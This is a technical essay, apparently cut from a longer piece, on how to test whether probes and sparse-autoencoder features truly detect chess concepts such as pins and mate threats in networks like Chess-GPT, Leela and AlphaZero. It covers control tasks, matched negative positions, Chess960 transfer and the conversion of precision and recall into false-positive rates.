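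Most of an untrained network's 75 per cent accuracy requires no knowledge of the game, because answering "empty" for every square is right for half the board at the start and for three-quarters of it once 16 pieces remain. Karvonen also gives an F1 score for each possible state of a square. F1 combines precision P and recall R in the formula 2PR / (P + R), so the score for a piece gives no credit for correctly leaving that piece off an empty square. The trained networks scored between 0.973 and 0.998 for every state. The untrained ones scored about 0.82 for empty squares and 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces.

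Probes on the untrained network scored highest for kings and lowest for knights and bishops. Kings spend much of the game on a few familiar squares, while knights and bishops usually leave their starting squares early, so these probes probably relied on where pieces tend to stand. The untrained network is a useful baseline here partly because its scores reflect those tendencies.

The choice of labels also had a large effect. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier write-up by Karvonen, reports 99.2 per cent accuracy for the 16-layer network trained on games by the Stockfish engine. That probe classified pieces as "mine" or "theirs", an idea taken from Neel Nanda's work on Othello. A probe with the labels "white" and "black" reached only 86 per cent. The untrained networks scored about 71 per cent in this version of the experiment. Someone who had tried only the "white"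 and "black" labels would have concluded that Chess-GPT tracks the board rather badly.

A probe with 99.2 per cent accuracy per square can still get many boards wrong. With 64 squares and an error rate of 0.8 per cent, boards average 0.51 errors. If no board has more than one error, 49 per cent of boards are fully correct. If errors are independent, the fully correct share is 0.992⁶⁴, or about 60 per cent. It is higher still if errors cluster, as they would whenever the probe's output fails to reflect a move and is wrong on both the old and the new square. If all errors came in such pairs, about three-quarters of boards would be fully correct.

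A single wrong square can change whether a recovered board shows a pin. For example, whether a rook on e8 pins a piece to a king on e1 depends on all eight squares of the e-file. If the probe's errors were independent across squares, it would get at least one of those eight wrong about 6 per cent of the time.

Karvonen also trained probes to estimate the players' strength. The first probe was off by 150 rating points on average, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. Most players in the data had similar ratings, so even a poor estimate was never far wrong. Karvonen then had the probe separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3 per cent on the untrained copy.

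That gap shows that training made something related to skill easier to read, but that something may not be skill itself. Karvonen concedes that the signal may be a feature that mostly correlates with skill. In a later test, the probe labelled 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games that began with random moves as low-skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* takes this as evidence that the network treats such games as weak play. A probe that detects unusual moves would give the same result.

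The comparison also does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Karvonen tested this separately for the board in 5,000 positions. In each, he picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's weights for that piece from the activations. If the network relies on this signal, it should then play as if the piece were gone. The share of the 16-layer network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from about 41 per cent to 92 per cent after the subtraction. The subtraction also made other pawns less distinct in the probe's readings.

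### The look-ahead probe

Jenner and colleagues used an untrained copy of Leela to check a probe that predicts the destination square of the player's second move, which comes after the current move and the opponent's reply. They tested the probe on puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of the network does not.

The probe is bilinear, so it is slightly more complex than a weighted sum. It takes the vector of the square where the first move lands and the vector of a candidate square, multiplies each by a trained matrix, and computes the dot product of the results. It predicts the candidate with the highest score. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, with a margin of 1 point. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised Leela was right 15 per cent of the time, with a margin of 2 points.

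The probe's accuracy on the untrained copy is 15 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for picking one of the 64 squares at random, so the untrained activations still contain some useful information, presumably the positions of the pieces. Accuracy on the trained model is 77 points higher because of what training did to the activations. The 15 per cent also confirms that a probe of this kind can't work out a tactical sequence alone.

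The comparison is much less informative about what the trained activations encode. They might represent the future move itself, or they might mark the most vulnerable square near the opposing king, which in many puzzles will be where that move lands. An untrained network would have learned neither. The probe also always outputs one of the 64 squares and has no option for "no planned move", so it has no false-positive rate in the usual sense. A test for false alarms would need positions in which Leela represents no particular next move, which the puzzle set excludes by design. Jenner and colleagues support their reading with other experiments that alter Leela's activations.

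### What "untrained" means

Researchers randomise different parts of a network. Li and colleagues randomised every weight in GPT-2, and random tags became harder to learn. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained representations of single words and randomised only the layers above them, which made random tags easier to learn. A linear probe reached 75.7 per cent on those tags, compared with 71.2 per cent on ELMo's first trained layer.

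A probe on Hewitt and Liang's partly untrained network scored 96.3 per cent on the real tags, and a probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6 per cent. By accuracy alone, training the upper layers made almost no difference. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the first probe relied mainly on recognising words and the second did not.

A chess study should report exactly what it reset. Leela's input already marks the piece on each square, and Jenner and colleagues note that it also includes a hand-made encoding of which squares a piece could reach from there in one move. A copy with random weights still receives both, so as a baseline for pins it has much more usable information than an untrained Chess-GPT, which receives only the characters of the move list.

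### Raw input

The third control trains the probe on the board encoding instead of the network's activations. The encoding of a single position is a list of 768 zeros and ones for the pieces, plus a few other numbers. The gain is the score on the activations minus the score on the encoding.

Pimentel and colleagues give a more general definition. They measure how much more information the activations carry about the label than a simplified version of the activations does. In theory this gain can't be negative, because simplifying can't add information. In their experiments, however, the estimated gain of BERT, a language model, over a simple representation of single words was negative for parts of speech in six of eleven languages. They attribute this to limited training data. The same problem could arise when a researcher compares a probe on AlphaZero's 16,384 activations with one on the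 network's 7,616 input numbers, because the probe on the activations has more weights to fit from the same positions.

A network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain any information about the board that the input lacks. With perfect probes, the activations would therefore never show a gain over the full board encoding. A gain for a linear probe means that the network has rearranged the information so that a weighted sum can recover it. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and want researchers to study it, though they admit that they have no precise definition of it.

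Pins illustrate the difference because no weighted sum of the board encoding can detect all of them. Suppose White has a king on e1 and Black has a rook on e8, with White to move and no other pins on the board. The space between the king and the rook could be empty, or it could contain a white knight on e3, a white knight on e5, or both. A single knight on either square is pinned. With no knight there is nothing to pin, and with two knights either may move because the other still shields the king.

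Let *c* be the probe's sum without knights, and let the knights on e3 and e5 add *u* and *v* respectively. The probe fires on both pins only if *c + u* and *c + v* are above zero, so their total, *2c + u + v*, must be above zero. It doesn't fire on the other two positions, with neither knight or with both, only if *c* and *c + u + v* are at most zero, so the same total must be at most zero. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

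If a linear probe on a network's activations gets all four positions right, the network must already have combined information about several squares. For a feature that the input already contains, such as a rook on e1, probing the activations gives no gain over probing the raw input. Most features fall between these two cases. A raw-input probe for pins will miss some cases but can still add up cues such as the number of pieces or the presence of queens, so researchers need to measure its score rather than assume it will be poor.

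An untrained network can also produce a gain over the raw input. Its random layers mix the inputs in thousands of nonlinear ways, and some of these mixtures may happen to help a probe detect pins. Researchers therefore need both the untrained network and the raw input as controls. If a probe on the trained network outperforms one on the raw input but not one on the untrained copy, the gain comes from the architecture rather than anything the network learned about chess.

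### Why a "rook faces king" probe passes

A supposed pin probe that actually detects an enemy piece in line with the king still beats random labels. For example, a probe that fires whenever an enemy rook lines up with the king, whatever stands between them, would very probably pass the other controls too.

Shuffling labels among positions with equal material and move number doesn't show whether a probe relies on a rook's location. Those two properties don't determine where the rook stands, so shuffling breaks the link between its location and the labels. A second probe trained on the shuffled labels therefore can't use the rook to predict them and scores lower, even if the first probe relied on the rook.

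The probe should also do better on trained than on untrained weights, because tracking the lines an opponent's rooks control helps a network play good chess. Jenner and colleagues identified 29 attention heads (components that move information between squares) in Leela whose attention follows the moves of a rook, a specialisation that random weights lack.

A linear probe on the raw input can't match one on the network's activations, for the same reason that it fails on pins. If the white king is on e1 or g1 and the black rook is on e8 or g8, there are four possible positions, and the rook faces the king in the two where they share a file. Any weighted sum of the raw input has the same combined total over those two positions as over the other two, so it can't be above zero for both of the first pair and at most zero for both of the second. A network that computes this alignment gives its probe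 a real gain over the raw input, but the gain comes from the alignment rather than the feature being tested.

The shuffling control would catch this probe if the researcher also grouped positions by whether an enemy rook lines up with the king. A probe that detects only this alignment gives the same output for every position in a group, so it scores the same on shuffled labels as on real ones and its selectivity is zero. The method works only for rival features that the researcher has thought of and can define by a rule.

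| Control | Rival explanation it removes | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each recurring item, such as a piece on a square | The probe has enough capacity to learn arbitrary labels equally well | Whether the regularity it found is a pin |
| Real labels shuffled within groups | The score comes from the grouping variables, such as material and move number | Any cue outside the groups, such as a rook facing the king |
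| Untrained weights | The architecture and the probe can produce the score without training | Which feature training made readable, and whether the network uses it |
| Raw input | A weighted sum can read the feature straight from the board encoding | Which combination of pieces the network has computed |

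## Negative positions sampled from games

To measure a false-positive rate, a researcher needs positions without the feature, and ordinary games contain millions of them. In the most common design, a program labels the positions in a large collection of games, and the researcher uses those with the feature as positives and a random sample of the rest as negatives. Because the negatives are chosen at random, few of them closely resemble the positives.

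### The AlphaZero study

Later work on chess has largely copied the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues, which drew balanced samples from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive. They trained a separate probe for each feature at every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved over a million training steps. Their plots show the layer and the point in training at which a feature becomes readable. They used the same human games throughout, rather than AlphaZero's own, so changes in a score cannot come from changes in the positions.

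Ten of McGrath and colleagues' features use a rule to test whether a given side has a particular type of piece (pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen) pinned to its king. These narrow definitions produce some look-alike negatives. A position with a pinned bishop and no pinned knight is a negative for the knight feature. Similarly, a knight that attacks a king and a queen doesn't count as forking them if it is pinned itself. McGrath and colleagues report one score per feature and network version, so the paper doesn't show how the probes did on such cases.

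That score is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1:

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of the recall R and 1 − F, where F is the false-positive rate, so s = R − F. Very different probes can therefore have the same score. With s = 0.8, a probe might detect 80 per cent of pins and never fire on a negative, or detect every pin and fire on 20 per cent of the negatives. If 2 per cent of positions in ordinary games have a pin, precision would be 100 per cent for the first probe and 9 per cent for the second. Because R cannot exceed 1, the average false-positive rate is at most 1 − s.

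As controls, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and probes to predict a number drawn at random for each position. These numbers do not recur, unlike the labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task, so the random-number control is a weaker test than theirs. A score well above zero would suggest a flaw in the procedure, but a score of zero does not show that the probe is bad at memorising.

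Many features became readable after about 32,000 training steps. Probes did well at detecting whether a side can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. The score for the mate threat kept rising through the layers, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without help from the tree search. That conclusion depends on whether the probe distinguishes positions with a mate threat from similar positions without one. A king facing mate usually has little cover and several enemy pieces nearby. If the probe fired just as often when such a king had one safe square left, it would be detecting an attack on the king rather than a mate threat, and the evidence for look-ahead would be much weaker.

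### What the largest errors had in common

McGrath and colleagues examined individual errors for one feature, Stockfish 8's total evaluation of a position. This evaluation is a number, so its probe's errors are predictions that are too high or too low, not false alarms. For the probe at layer 10 of the fully trained network, they squared the difference between prediction and label for each of 30,000 test positions and looked at the largest 0.05 per cent, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's evaluation, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

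The pattern makes sense given how the two engines search. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function does not need to be accurate halfway through an exchange of queens. AlphaZero's search can stop at that point, so its network has to take the coming capture into account. The probe had apparently learned this from the activations. The outliers also lay close together on a two-dimensional map of the activations. Many other clusters of positions with extreme evaluations contained no outliers, so an extreme evaluation alone does not explain the pattern.

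McGrath and colleagues say that this was the first combination of feature, layer and training step they tried, and that they did not tune the cutoff. They don't report how often Black's queen could be taken in the other test positions, which would be the natural comparison, although in serious games the share must be far below 100 per cent.

With a yes-or-no probe, a researcher can similarly sort the negatives by *w · z + b* and inspect those with the highest values. If nearly all of them have a rook facing the king, the researcher can then collect many such positions and measure how often the probe fires on them. The researcher can't estimate that rate from the top of the sorted list, because those positions were selected for their high outputs.

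McGrath and colleagues write that a probe cannot distinguish a feature from a property that tends to occur with it, even on held-out positions. They also softened their main claim. In 2021 they wrote that AlphaZero's activations can "reliably reconstruct" many human concepts, but in the 2022 journal version they say that this is possible "at least in part".

### Balanced samples from other networks

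Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, made the method usable without DeepMind's computing power by training small AlphaZero-style networks on 4-by-5 and 6-by-6 boards. There is no archive of human games for these boards, so they had saved versions of their networks play one another, with some noise in the choice of moves for variety. They sampled a tenth of the resulting positions, labelled them, and continued until each of four features had 250,000 positives and 250,000 negatives. Probes trained on random labels scored about 0 in every layer.

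The network for the larger board learned to represent whether its king was in check. The one for the smaller board did so only weakly, although it had learned to draw almost every game, the correct result with best play. Hammersborg and Strümke report only accuracy corrected for guessing, so the weak score could mean that the probe missed most checks, or that it often detected check when there was none. They used a fifth of each set for validation, which gave them 50,000 negatives per feature. If these were independent, they were enough to distinguish the two cases by estimating the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point.

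A second study, *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023), repeated the AlphaZero experiments on a Leela network with the same architecture, because AlphaZero is not public. They probed 12 versions of the network for eight features and one set of random labels. The results closely resembled those for AlphaZero. The network first came to represent whether its king was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat.

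This paper, too, doesn't give a separate rate for negatives or state the size or balance of the datasets. The balance matters because the correction for guessing assumes that half the positions are positive. If only 5 per cent of positions were checks, a probe that always answered "no check" would be right 95 per cent of the time and would score 0.9 after the correction.

Labelling rules can differ as well, even for features with the same name. McGrath and colleagues call an open file contested if each side has a rook or queen on it. Hammersborg and Strümke describe the feature as both players having rooks on the file. An open file with a rook from one side and a queen from the other is therefore a positive under the first rule and a negative under the second.

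### Probe accuracy and playing strength

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, used the small evaluation network in Stockfish 15.1 to test whether a high probe score means that a feature is useful to the network. For each of six features, they trained a new network without the positions that contained the feature, then had it play 9,000 games against a network trained on the full data. The table gives each new network's loss in playing strength, measured in Elo points.

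| Feature missing from the training data | Elo loss |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on squares of opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

They then probed the ordinary network with a million positions from the website Lichess, downsampling the larger class to balance each feature. Probe accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, yet the Elo loss was about twice as large for the bishop pair. Across the six features, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the Elo loss was 0.69. It rose to 0.83 when they used the fall in accuracy from the ordinary network to the one that had never seen the feature, and to 0.92 when the probe was a small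 neural network. But with only six features, a correlation of 0.69 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.3 to 0.96 by the usual approximation. The contrast between bishops and knights is better evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to a feature's usefulness.

Pálsson and Björnsson use "false positives" to mean features that a probe can detect but that do not help the network. They report only accuracy, not how often a probe gives a positive result on negative positions. A probe for one of their features, "only one side has a queen", should give a negative result both when each side has a queen and when neither does. If the probe had only learned to detect that a queen is missing, it would be right about middlegames with both queens and wrong about every endgame without queens. Its accuracy would then depend on how many of those endgames the sample contained.

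A linear probe can miss information that a network does represent. In the same study, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress chess positions into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, although the reconstruction showed that the information was still there. A small neural network used as a probe could recover it.

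### Why most sampled negatives are easy

Random sampling produces look-alikes only as often as they occur in games. McGrath and colleagues' smallest training set had 50,363 positions, half of them negatives. If look-alikes make up 0.5 per cent of all negatives, as in the earlier example, that set would contain about 125. A probe could misclassify all of them and its training accuracy would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

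Training therefore puts little pressure on a probe to tell look-alikes from real pins. The penalty that keeps a sparse probe simple makes this worse, because every additional weight increases it. A weight that would correct only 125 positions out of 50,000 may add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. McGrath and colleagues describe a related effect with hypothetical activations that mark, square by square, whether the opponent's queen can be captured. A sparse probe might put weight only on the squares where queens are captured most often, and so miss real cases on the other squares even though the network has marked them all correctly. With look-alikes, leaving out weights in this way would produce false alarms.

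Most other negatives are easy to classify for reasons unrelated to the feature. They include endgames without a piece that could pin anything and many positions from the first few moves, when lines are still closed. A probe can classify them all as negative without using information about any line between a king and an attacker.

The sample contains too few look-alikes, but a targeted search of the games could find enough to fill a whole test set. If the average game lasts 40 moves, 100,000 games contain about 8 million positions before duplicates are removed. At 0.5 per cent, about 40,000 of these would be look-alikes.

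### Matching positives and negatives

Matching makes sampled negatives harder without requiring the researcher to guess exactly which look-alike will fool the probe. Each positive gets a negative partner that agrees with it on general properties of the position. For pins, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Take a position with a pin.
2. Search other games for positions without a pin that have the same material, the same side to move, a similar number of moves played and a similar engine evaluation.
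3. Pick one of them at random and remove it from the pool.
4. If there is none, set the pinned position aside and report how many were lost in this way.

Matching negatives to positives by game phase can change a detector's score. Suppose that 80 per cent of positions with a pin are middlegames, but only 50 per cent of those without one are. A detector that fires on every middlegame has a recall of 80 per cent, a false-positive rate of 50 per cent and a score of 0.3. After matching, 80 per cent of the negatives are also middlegames, so the false-positive rate rises to 80 per cent and the score falls to zero. Stockfish's piece-count groups are a convenient scale for the phase. Pálsson and Björnsson explain that its network sends each position through one of eight sub-networks based on the number of pieces left, with a new sub-network for every four pieces.

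Material matters most for features that arise during exchanges. In games between good players, the side to move can usually capture a queen only because its own queen has just been taken, so it is a queen down. A probe for "can capture the opponent's queen" could therefore do well by detecting that one side has a queen and the other does not. Matched negatives would include positions in which the side to move is a queen down but cannot capture the opponent's queen, and such a probe would fail on them.

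The same case shows why the side to move belongs on the list. The chance to recapture lasts for a single turn, so the feature is nearly always present for one side and absent for the other. A pin can last for many moves, so the side to move predicts it less well. Matching on the side to move is still easy, because White is to move in half the positions in any game.

Evaluation is harder to control for. A fork often wins material, so a probe for forks could rely on the network's estimate of who is winning. Matching on evaluation removes that cue, but because the fork contributes to the evaluation, an equally good position without one must owe its advantage to something else, such as an extra pawn. If material has to match as well, few matching positions may remain, and they may be unusual. It is safer to match evaluations within broad bands, perhaps a pawn wide, and to report the false-positive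 rate with and without evaluation matching. The evaluation should come from an engine that has calculated all captures to the end, because a static evaluation can be far off in the middle of an exchange, as the outliers in the AlphaZero study show.

Exact partners become scarce when positions must match on many properties. A researcher can instead train a simple classifier to predict the pin from material, move number, side to move and evaluation alone. The researcher then pairs positions with nearly the same predicted probability, which epidemiologists call a propensity score. The two positions in a pair may differ in material or move number, but over the whole set these properties no longer help to predict the label.

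Some features are too entangled with others to have matched negatives. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen under an absolute pin that the other side can capture. If the queen left the line, its king would be in check. No other position differs only in whether the queen can be captured.

Matching on these properties, like shuffling labels within groups, does not reveal whether a probe detects only a rook facing the king. To test for this, the researcher has to match on that alignment as well, or build positions that contain it.

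Taking the negative position from the same game as the positive can also help. If a pin arises on one move, the position two half-moves earlier has the same side to move, usually the same material, and often a similar evaluation. Such pairs are much better controlled than positions from different games. They still differ by one move from each side, and a probe could respond to those moves instead of the pin.

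### Testing on Chess960

Negatives from ordinary games, matched or not, cannot show how a probe behaves on unusual boards. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests this with Chess960, a variant in which the back-rank pieces start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. The network is the 270-million-parameter transformer mentioned earlier, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 at closer to amateur level.

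For standard chess, the researchers used six themes from a published suite of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions, 40 for each theme. Two of the three kinds of probe were linear: an ordinary logistic probe and a concept vector, which learns weights that give a position with the theme a higher sum than a position without it. The table shows the linear probes' accuracy in per cent after training on standard chess only.

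| Theme | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic, standard | Logistic, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advance of the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
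| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

The third probe, a small neural network, did worse on both kinds of chess. Across all three probes and six themes, accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, and by 7.6 on average. Only four of the 18 drops reached 10 points, so the abstract's figure of a 10 to 20 per cent drop overstates the results.

The paper takes the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns and not on abstract concepts. Accuracy alone cannot settle this, because it does not distinguish misses from false positives. For example, the concept vector for knight outposts lost about 11 points. On a balanced test set, this could mean that recall fell by 22 points while the false-positive rate stayed the same. That would fit the paper's explanation, since a probe that had learned familiar set-ups would fail to recognise an outpost without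 them. But it could equally mean that recall stayed the same and the false-positive rate rose by 22 points, because unfamiliar boards set off the probe whether or not they contain an outpost.

A general shift could also be responsible. If Chess960 raises the probe's sum on every board, recall and false alarms both go up, and a new threshold would fix much of the problem. Concept vectors, however, are trained by comparing pairs of positions, and a shift that affects both positions equally does not change which has the higher sum. If their accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, such a shift cannot explain their losses, which were about as large as those of the logistic probes.

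The paper defines the negatives only as boards without the concept and does not explain where they come from. If they are positions that illustrate one of the other themes, some labels are probably wrong. A position that an expert chose for its knight outpost may well have an open file too, and a probe that correctly detected the file would then be marked wrong. The baseline accuracy also depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. If each theme's 40 positions were compared with the other 200, a probe that never reported the concept would reach 83 per cent, more than any probe in the table achieved on Chess960. If there were 40 of each, guessing would give 50 per cent.

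The sizes of the individual drops are not very reliable. With 40 positives and 40 negatives, an accuracy of 72 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is as large as most of the drops. But accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The researchers also trained probes on Chess960 positions alone, and for several themes these did worse on Chess960 than probes trained on standard chess. For knight outposts, the logistic probe reached 58.9 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for the one trained on standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* suggests that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network. A simpler explanation is that the probes had too little data. With five-fold cross-validation, a probe had about 32 positive examples from which to fit 1,024 weights.

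### The skill probe and random openings

Karvonen's skill probe for Chess-GPT raises the more basic question of what counts as a negative. The probe correctly classified 90.5 per cent of players in normal games, but it classified 99.4 per cent as low-skill when the game opened with random moves. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's account of the test, gives the number of random moves as 20.

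Whether these outputs are errors depends on what the label measures. If it measures the players' rating, there is no correct value, because no player chose the opening moves, and the probe has no "neither" output. If it measures the quality of the moves so far, "low-skill" is correct. If it measures the strength of whoever takes over after the random moves, "low-skill" may be wrong, since that player could be a grandmaster.

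The result also depends on which class one treats as the feature. The probe classified only 0.6 per cent of the random games as strong play, an excellent false-positive rate if strong play is the feature. If weak players are the feature, nearly all the random games are false positives, because no weak players took part in them. The accuracy of 90.5 per cent does not show how the errors on normal games divide between the two classes.

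Karvonen ran the test because the larger version of Chess-GPT won about 70 per cent of its games against Stockfish's lowest level from the normal starting position, but only 17 per cent after 20 random moves. The model learned to predict how games continue, and a game that opens with random moves is likely to continue with weak play. The model may therefore still be able to play well but be imitating weak players.

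Karvonen averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, then added the difference to the activations during play. After random openings, the larger network's win rate rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. From the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. Adding a vector taken from the probe's own weights raised the win rate after random openings almost as much, to 42.2 per cent.

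This is good evidence that the direction the probe reads affects how well the network plays, and that "low-skill" describes something real about the network's state in these games. It does not rule out that the probe instead detects unusual moves, which weak players make more often.

Better negatives could help distinguish a probe that tracks the quality of play from one that responds to familiar moves. Weak players often know the first ten moves of a popular opening by heart, so a researcher could pair their games with games by strong players that begin with the same ten moves. If the probe classifies both groups as strong at that point, it is responding to familiar moves. In a second test, a strong engine could play both sides after a random opening. If the probe tracks the quality of play, its output should gradually change as good moves accumulate, even if the position remains unlike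 any in the training data.

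## False firings of features found without labels

Training a linear probe requires labelled positions, including negatives. Other methods look for recurring patterns in a network's activations without labels, and a person then decides what each pattern means. This process doesn't require anyone to collect negative positions, so a convincing name may fit only some of a pattern's firings.

### How the patterns are learned

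A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write this as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as *x*. Each *f* measures how strongly its pattern is present. To compute it, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the activations, much as a probe does, and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on the *f* values, which leaves most of them at zero for any one position. The patterns are called sparse features, and a sparse feature fires when its *f* exceeds a threshold.

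A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of one of the network's processing steps from that step's input, so its sparse features describe what the step computes. Lin and colleagues trained transcoders for Leela, and a counterpart for its attention steps, and let only 30 sparse features of each kind fire on a square. Each of the 15 layers has 16,384 sparse features of each kind, for a total of almost half a million, all unnamed.

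### What the strongest firings leave out

Researchers usually name a sparse feature by collecting the positions where it fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. But these positions are the least likely to reveal a mistake in the name.

Suppose a sparse feature fires whenever an enemy rook lines up with the king, and fires hardest when exactly one piece stands between them. Its 20 strongest firings may all show an absolute pin, and anyone who looked only at those would call it a pin detector. But if only 2,000 of its 10,000 firings involve a pin, that label is wrong for 80% of them. The 3/*n* rule for zero errors doesn't apply to the 20 boards, because they aren't a random sample of the firings. They also don't show how many pins the feature misses, because it fires on all 20.

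Scoring the firings for consistency has the same weakness. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to rate how consistent each feature's firings were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73, and the network's ordinary neurons 2.05. The comparison with neurons is informative because the players judged both in the same way, but the score of 4.15 does not show how often a feature stays silent when it should fire. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a paper on explaining the sparse features of language models, gives a similar task to a language model. Its prompt includes only examples that activate the feature, with an instruction to treat the strongest activation in each as the primary evidence.

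*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a better procedure. A language model receives examples that activate a supposed reasoning feature and tries to show that the feature is misnamed. It writes text that contains the suspected surface pattern but no reasoning, to provoke false firings. It also paraphrases reasoning that activated the feature, to test whether the feature stops firing when the wording changes. In chess, a program can find both kinds of counterexample in ordinary games if someone first turns the feature's name into a rule the program can check.

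### The rules for Leela

Lin and colleagues wrote such rules for 21 of their named features. They counted a feature as active on a square if its value there was above 10 per cent of its maximum, and examined up to 1,000 firings of each feature. The table gives six of the results.

| Squares where the rule expects a firing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight stands there | 100% | 100% |
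| One's own knight can reach it | 100% | 61.3% |
| It has the same colour as the square of one's own king | 100% | 8.6% |
| An opponent's rook covers it along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A queen can be exchanged for the opponent's queen | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The opponent's queen threatens to give mate there | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The perfect score for knights is expected, because that feature comes from the first layer and Leela's input already marks where the knights are. The tactical features are less accurate. About a third of the mate-threat feature's firings are on squares where there is no such threat. With 1,000 independent firings, the margin of error on that figure would be about 3 percentage points.

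The recall figures are less certain than the precision figures, which depend only on the firings. Lin and colleagues say they computed both rates from the capped samples of firings, which doesn't explain how they counted misses. If they looked for misses only on boards where the feature fired somewhere, they left out boards where it missed every case, and the true recall is lower.

The 21 features were also selected from almost half a million, and Lin and colleagues present them as examples of features that a person can interpret. The rates therefore don't measure how accurate a name for a randomly chosen feature would be.

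### Splitting explains the misses but not the false alarms

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several sparse features divide up what a person would call one concept. One feature might fire on mate threats along a diagonal and another on threats along a file. Each would miss most mate threats, and so would have low recall when scored against a rule that covers them all. The feature for squares of the king's colour fits this account, since it never fires on a square of the wrong colour but fires on fewer than one in ten of the right ones.

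However, splitting cannot explain low precision. A sparse feature that fired only on some mate threats would still have a precision of 100 per cent, because every firing would be on a mate threat. A precision of 67 per cent means that the feature also fires outside the concept.

Lin and colleagues have a separate explanation for the false firings. Their rules give a yes-or-no answer, so a faint activation on an irrelevant square counts as a full false positive, even with the 10 per cent threshold. This is easy to test by sorting the firings by strength and calculating the precision of each group. If the false positives are noise, precision should approach 100 per cent among the strongest firings. If a fifth of the strongest firings are also wrong, the feature is misnamed. Lin and colleagues report only one precision per feature, so their results do not distinguish the two cases.

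They also write that consistently high precision, especially for rare tactical patterns, supports their interpretations. But precision is not consistent across the six features they class as complex tactics, ranging from 64.5 to 98.3 per cent. The rarity of the patterns does support their interpretations. If 1 per cent of squares are the target of a mate threat, a feature that fired at random would have a precision of 1 per cent. A precision of 67 per cent is therefore strong evidence that the feature is connected with mate threats, though much weaker evidence that the connection is exact.

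### From precision and recall to a false-positive rate

Precision and recall can be converted into a false-positive rate if the prevalence is known. Let *P* be the precision, *R* the recall, *q* the share of all squares that satisfy the rule, and *F* the share of all squares on which the feature fires. The squares that both satisfy the rule and produce a firing make up a share *Rq* of all squares. They also make up a share *PF*, since *P* is the fraction of firings that are correct. Therefore

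F = Rq / P

The false alarms are the incorrect firings, a share *F*(1 − *P*) of all squares. Dividing by the share of squares that are negative gives

false-positive rate = F(1 − P) / (1 − q)

If *q* is 1 per cent for the mate-threat feature, then 1,000 out of 100,000 squares are the target of a threat. The feature fires on 100 of them. These are 67 per cent of its firings, so it fires about 149 times, and 49 of those are false alarms. The false-positive rate over the 99,000 negative squares is therefore about 0.05 per cent, although a third of the firings are wrong.

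The true prevalence is probably lower. If one position in ten contains a single such square, *q* is about 0.16 per cent and the false-positive rate falls to 0.008 per cent. For rare properties, the calculated false-positive rate is nearly proportional to the assumed prevalence, so a study should report the prevalence it measured.

False-positive rate and precision can rank features in opposite orders. The queen-exchange feature has a false-positive rate of 0.17 per cent, more than three times that of the mate-threat feature, yet its precision is higher at the same assumed prevalence of 1 per cent. It fires more often, producing more true positives as well as more false positives.

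### Which number to report

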